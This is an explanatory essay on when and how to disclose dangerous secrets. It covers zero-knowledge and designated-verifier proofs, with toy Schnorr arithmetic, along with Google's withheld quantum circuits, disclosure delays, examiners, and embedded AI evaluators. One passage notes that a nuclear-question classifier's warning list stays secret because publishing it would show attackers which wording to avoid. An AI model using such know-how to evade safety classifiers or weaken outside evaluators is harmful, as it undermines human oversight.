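Attention could matter more for a secret with no published clue. Suppose ten people are working on a problem, and each has a 2% chance of solving it in any year. On average, one of them will succeed in five years. If an announcement brings in 90 more people who are equally able, the average falls to six months. With 1,000 people, it is 18 days. Most newcomers will be less able than the specialists, but the announcement also encourages the specialists to work harder.

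### What a delay is worth

Babbush and colleagues agree that estimates of this kind have usually been published in full, including their own team's earlier ones. But they argue that quantum computers are now close enough for a detailed design to help an attacker. They think the estimates themselves should stay public so that people don't delay moving to safer cryptography. They compare their decision to the usual practice of waiting for a patch before publishing a software flaw, which normally takes a few months but can take longer for flaws in hardware or technical standards.

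Trail of Bits contrasts zero-knowledge proofs with the usual practice, in which the finder publishes the details of a flaw about 30 days after a patch becomes available. The delay gives users time to install the patch and keeps unskilled attackers from exploiting the flaw straight away. A zero-knowledge proof can persuade people that a patch is urgent, but it doesn't give defenders the details, which many of them need. Google also set no date for releasing its circuits. A prover who withholds something for years could at least commit to a date on which outsiders will review the decision to withhold it.

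The value of a delay depends on when attackers could use the secret and when the fix will be in place. Suppose the makers of PaperView, the imaginary document viewer, need 45 days to write a patch and its users need another 30 days to install it. If the researcher publishes her exploit immediately, attackers have 75 days to use it, compared with 15 days if it stays secret for the first 60.

A two-month delay had almost no benefit for Google's circuits, because attackers also need a quantum computer. In a 29 April post in *Archive for April, 2026*, Aaronson (2026) reports that some of the most reputable people in quantum hardware expect a machine that can break today's cryptography to be possible by around 2029. If one exists at the start of 2029 and digital currencies finish changing their cryptography at the start of 2031, attackers have two years, whether they learn the circuits in March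 2026 or in June. Secrecy would help only if it lasted beyond the start of 2029.

The warning could do much more good than the secrecy. If developers finish six months earlier because of Google's figures, attackers have 18 months instead of 24. Open publication would have given the same warning, so Gidney is right that the proof added little in this case. But the announcement may have done a lot of good compared with saying nothing.

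His conclusion doesn't extend to every dangerous secret. Replacements for elliptic curves already exist, and publishing a better attack gives people a reason to adopt them. But publishing a PaperView exploit before there is a patch would help attackers the same day. If someone publishes a dangerous laboratory protocol and no vaccine or treatment exists, defenders may have nothing to adopt.

### The case for saying nothing

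In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares Google's choice to one made in 1940, when the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needs and did not publish the answer. Scientists had published their results on fission openly the year before. The cryptographers and security experts Aaronson most respects rejected the comparison. They told him that their field had decades of experience with this question and that the answer is to publish. They added that if publishing frightens people who still use vulnerable systems, perhaps those people need to be frightened.

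The objection is a good one, because people can replace their cryptography but could not upgrade a city to withstand an atomic bomb. The comparison also fits Google's decision badly because Frisch and Peierls didn't announce that they had a secret calculation. They sent a memorandum to the British government, so rivals didn't learn what result to aim for or who had found it.

In an earlier post, *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, Aaronson predicted that researchers would at some point stop publishing detailed estimates of what a code-breaking machine needs, which is closer to what the physicists chose. He said that this point might already have passed.

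In *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, Marin Ivezic (2026), a consultant on quantum security, argues that the failure of Google's secrecy will push institutions towards withholding results. He expects lawyers and security officials to conclude that partial disclosure doesn't work, and that a laboratory which publishes nothing gives rivals no figures to match. He repeats rumours that companies are already withholding results, but says he can't verify them.

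His historical examples are stronger evidence. IBM researchers discovered an important method of attacking ciphers in 1974 and kept it secret at the request of the National Security Agency. Outsiders rediscovered it only in the late 1980s. A mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, devised the method now known as RSA in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. But Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published the same method in 1977, so even complete silence delayed public discovery by no more than four years. These examples also leave out any silent secrets that never became public.

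Saying nothing leaves defenders without a warning. The quantum computing company Oratomic, whose paper appeared within hours of Google's, made the opposite choice for a related reason. According to Ivezic, it published complete estimates for its own type of machine and argued that credible figures give researchers, companies and governments a better basis for planning than speculation.

### Proofs for one recipient

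A prover can also convince a few people and leave everyone else in doubt. In 1996 the cryptographers Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo described a **designated-verifier proof**, which convinces only the recipient the prover chooses.

Suppose a researcher wants to convince a regulator of a claim. She proves that either the claim is true or she knows the regulator's secret key. The regulator knows that nobody else has its key, so it concludes that the claim is true. If it passes the proof to a newspaper, the newspaper can't tell whether the researcher or the regulator made it.

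Schnorr's protocol, with the same small numbers as before, shows how this works. All results are remainders after division by 23, and exponents are remainders after division by 11. The researcher's secret is 7 and her public value is 2, because 3⁷ leaves a remainder of 2. The regulator's secret key is 4 and its public key is 12, because 3⁴ leaves 12. The researcher has to show that she knows at least one of the two secrets.

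1. She starts her own half honestly by picking k = 4, which gives the opening value 12.
2. She fakes the regulator's half as a simulator would. She picks the challenge 3 and the answer 2, and works out that the matching opening value is 3.
3. A hash of the statement and both opening values gives a total challenge, say 8. The two halves must share it, so her own half gets 8 − 3 = 5.
4. She answers that challenge with 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which leaves 6 after division by 11.

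Anyone can check both halves by dividing by 23: 3⁶ and 12 × 2⁵ both leave a remainder of 16, and 3² and 3 × 12³ both leave 9. She can fake one half but not both, because the total is fixed only after the opening values.

The regulator could have produced the same proof. It would fake the researcher's half by choosing the challenge 5 and the answer 6, which gives the opening value 12. It would start its own half with k = 1, which gives the opening value 3. The total is again 8, so its own half gets the challenge 3, and the answer is 1 + 3 × 4 = 13, which leaves 2 after division by 11. All the numbers match the researcher's, so they are not evidence of who produced the proof.

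The same idea works for more complex claims if the public test R also accepts the recipient's secret key as a witness. Interactive proofs such as those from Cheesecloth have a similar effect, because a recording of the session doesn't convince an outsider.

This protection has limits. Someone who watches the researcher send the proof knows that she made it, so she should encrypt it. The recipient could also create its key inside an enclave whose code never uses the key to fake proofs. An attestation of that code would then make the proof convincing to everyone. The recipient also learns the statement and can repeat it. If a respected regulator announces that it has checked the statement, many people will believe it without seeing any proof.

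A prover can also reduce the risk to herself by publishing anonymously. A zero-knowledge proof is equally valid whoever made it, so the locksmith doesn't have to sign hers. She can include a commitment to her name and open it years later to claim credit. This partly answers Gidney's point about pressure on the holder. Anonymity would have worked less well for Google, because few teams could have designed those circuits.

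### Private notice

A software maintainer needs the full details to repair a flaw, so a private report is usually better than a proof. Whether to report to a government is harder to decide. Google consulted the American government before publishing, but governments also break codes, and an agency that receives a new attack may prefer to keep it secret. Ivezic notes that the United States has a process for deciding when to disclose the software flaws its agencies discover. He proposes an equivalent for quantum attacks, with published criteria and a preference for telling defenders.

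Private notice also requires someone to notify. No company owns Bitcoin or can change its cryptography on its own, and its developers and users would have to discuss any change in public. Telling one government would leave users elsewhere unprotected.

### Human examiners

In practice, the main alternative to a proof is an examiner who reads the secret and reports on it. A zero-knowledge proof requires publishing an exact statement, but an examiner can study every detail and tell the public only that a problem is real and serious. She can also judge things that no one can write a test for.

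Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to examine the flaws that its models report. The firms reproduce each flaw, rate its severity and write the report for the maintainer, so they learn as much as an attacker would want to know. The public gets the confirmation rate, 94.2% by November 2026, and can read the details of some flaws after the disclosure deadline.

Anthropic selected these firms and decides which findings they see. It warns that a firm can wrongly confirm or reject a finding, and it considers the number of patches a more reliable measure. The confirmed total includes real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as bugs in code that users can't normally reach. A second team, not chosen by Anthropic, could test the firms' work by rechecking a random sample. If 5% of the confirmations were wrong, rechecking 100 of them would have a more than 99% chance of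 including at least one wrong confirmation.

Human review is also slow. The firms reviewed 6,376 findings in about a year and left 31,590 candidates unreviewed. At that rate, the rest would take about five years, which is one reason Anthropic now sends some unchecked reports to maintainers. Adding reviewers would speed this up but increase the risk of a leak. If each of 30 reviewers has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 26%.

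Government experts can examine secrets that no private firm may see. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, helped Anthropic build a classifier that separates dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or policy. The agency couldn't share its knowledge of weapons design, so it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's staff were allowed to read. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and reported 96% accuracy in early tests.

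The agency learned how Anthropic's models respond to dangerous questions, and Anthropic learned which topics worry weapons experts. The public got a figure that nobody outside the project can check, because publishing the list would show attackers which wording to avoid. The agency is more independent than a contractor because it doesn't depend on Anthropic for money. But it helped design the classifier, so it isn't a neutral judge of how well the classifier works.

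Evaluators who work inside a company could learn much more. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators a permanent place inside it, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see training runs and models used only internally, which proofs attached to replies to customers don't cover. They could also notice if the company ran a test and never reported it.

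How much the public can learn from evaluators depends on the evaluators' contracts. If the company can edit their reports or end their access after a bad one, readers can't assume that silence means they found no problems. Evaluators who spend every day with the company's staff may also come to share their assumptions, and some will hope for a job there. An outside body could reduce these problems by choosing and paying the evaluators, moving them between companies, and letting them publish a short verdict without the company's permission.

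### Who gets which version

In the earlier example, the researcher could safely tell the public that some input crashes PaperView 3.2, because attackers would still have two million lines of code to search. The same statement about a hospital pump with only 3,000 lines of code would reveal too much, especially if its maker needs two years to update every pump. Who should see the proof depends on how much an attacker would have to search, how long a fix would take and whether an attacker can act now.

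| Secret | People who can fix it | Chosen outsiders | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperView flaw, patch due in weeks | Full details at once | Private proof for a large customer that must act early | Dated hash now, details 30 days after the patch |
| Flaw in a small hospital pump, update due in two years | Full details at once | Private warning to regulators and hospitals, backed by an examiner | Dated hash only |
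| Cheaper quantum attack on cryptography that people can already replace | Full method | Full method | Full method, while no machine can run it |
| Dangerous laboratory protocol with no defence | Nobody yet | A very small number of cleared examiners | Nothing |

The third row follows Gidney's advice and would change if a suitable quantum computer were about to appear. The drawback of the last row is that the public has to trust the examiners completely and may never learn that they existed.

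### Hype and extortion

A prover may also want attention for the wrong reasons. A company raising money can prove something true but unimpressive and let the headlines exaggerate it. It can also skip the proof and say its results are too dangerous to show. Ivezic worries that if serious laboratories stop publishing, this excuse will become more convincing, and sellers of worthless products will claim to be keeping secrets too.

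He suggests a test that doesn't reveal the method. A company that claims to break RSA can factor a number from a public challenge, and one that claims to break elliptic curves can sign a message with a key that nobody gave it. A company whose AI model finds software flaws could search a program chosen by a sceptic and report any flaws privately to the program's maintainers. Success on a task the company didn't choose is usually better evidence than a proof about a secret it picked.

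Someone could also profit from fear by betting that a digital currency will fall and then publishing a proof of an attack on it. Google's team wanted to avoid frightening people with unsupported estimates, but a sound proof can undermine confidence in a currency too. Trail of Bits adds that attackers could spread fear with forged proofs of quantum breakthroughs, which is a reason to check a frightening proof especially carefully before repeating it.

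Proofs would also help blackmailers. A criminal who threatens to sell an exploit has to convince the victim that it works, but showing it would let the victim repair the flaw and refuse to pay. A zero-knowledge proof would let him show that the exploit works without revealing it. He still can't prove that he will delete it after the victim pays, so the victim might face the same demand again. The victim does learn which program has a flaw, and can spend the money on finding the flaw instead.
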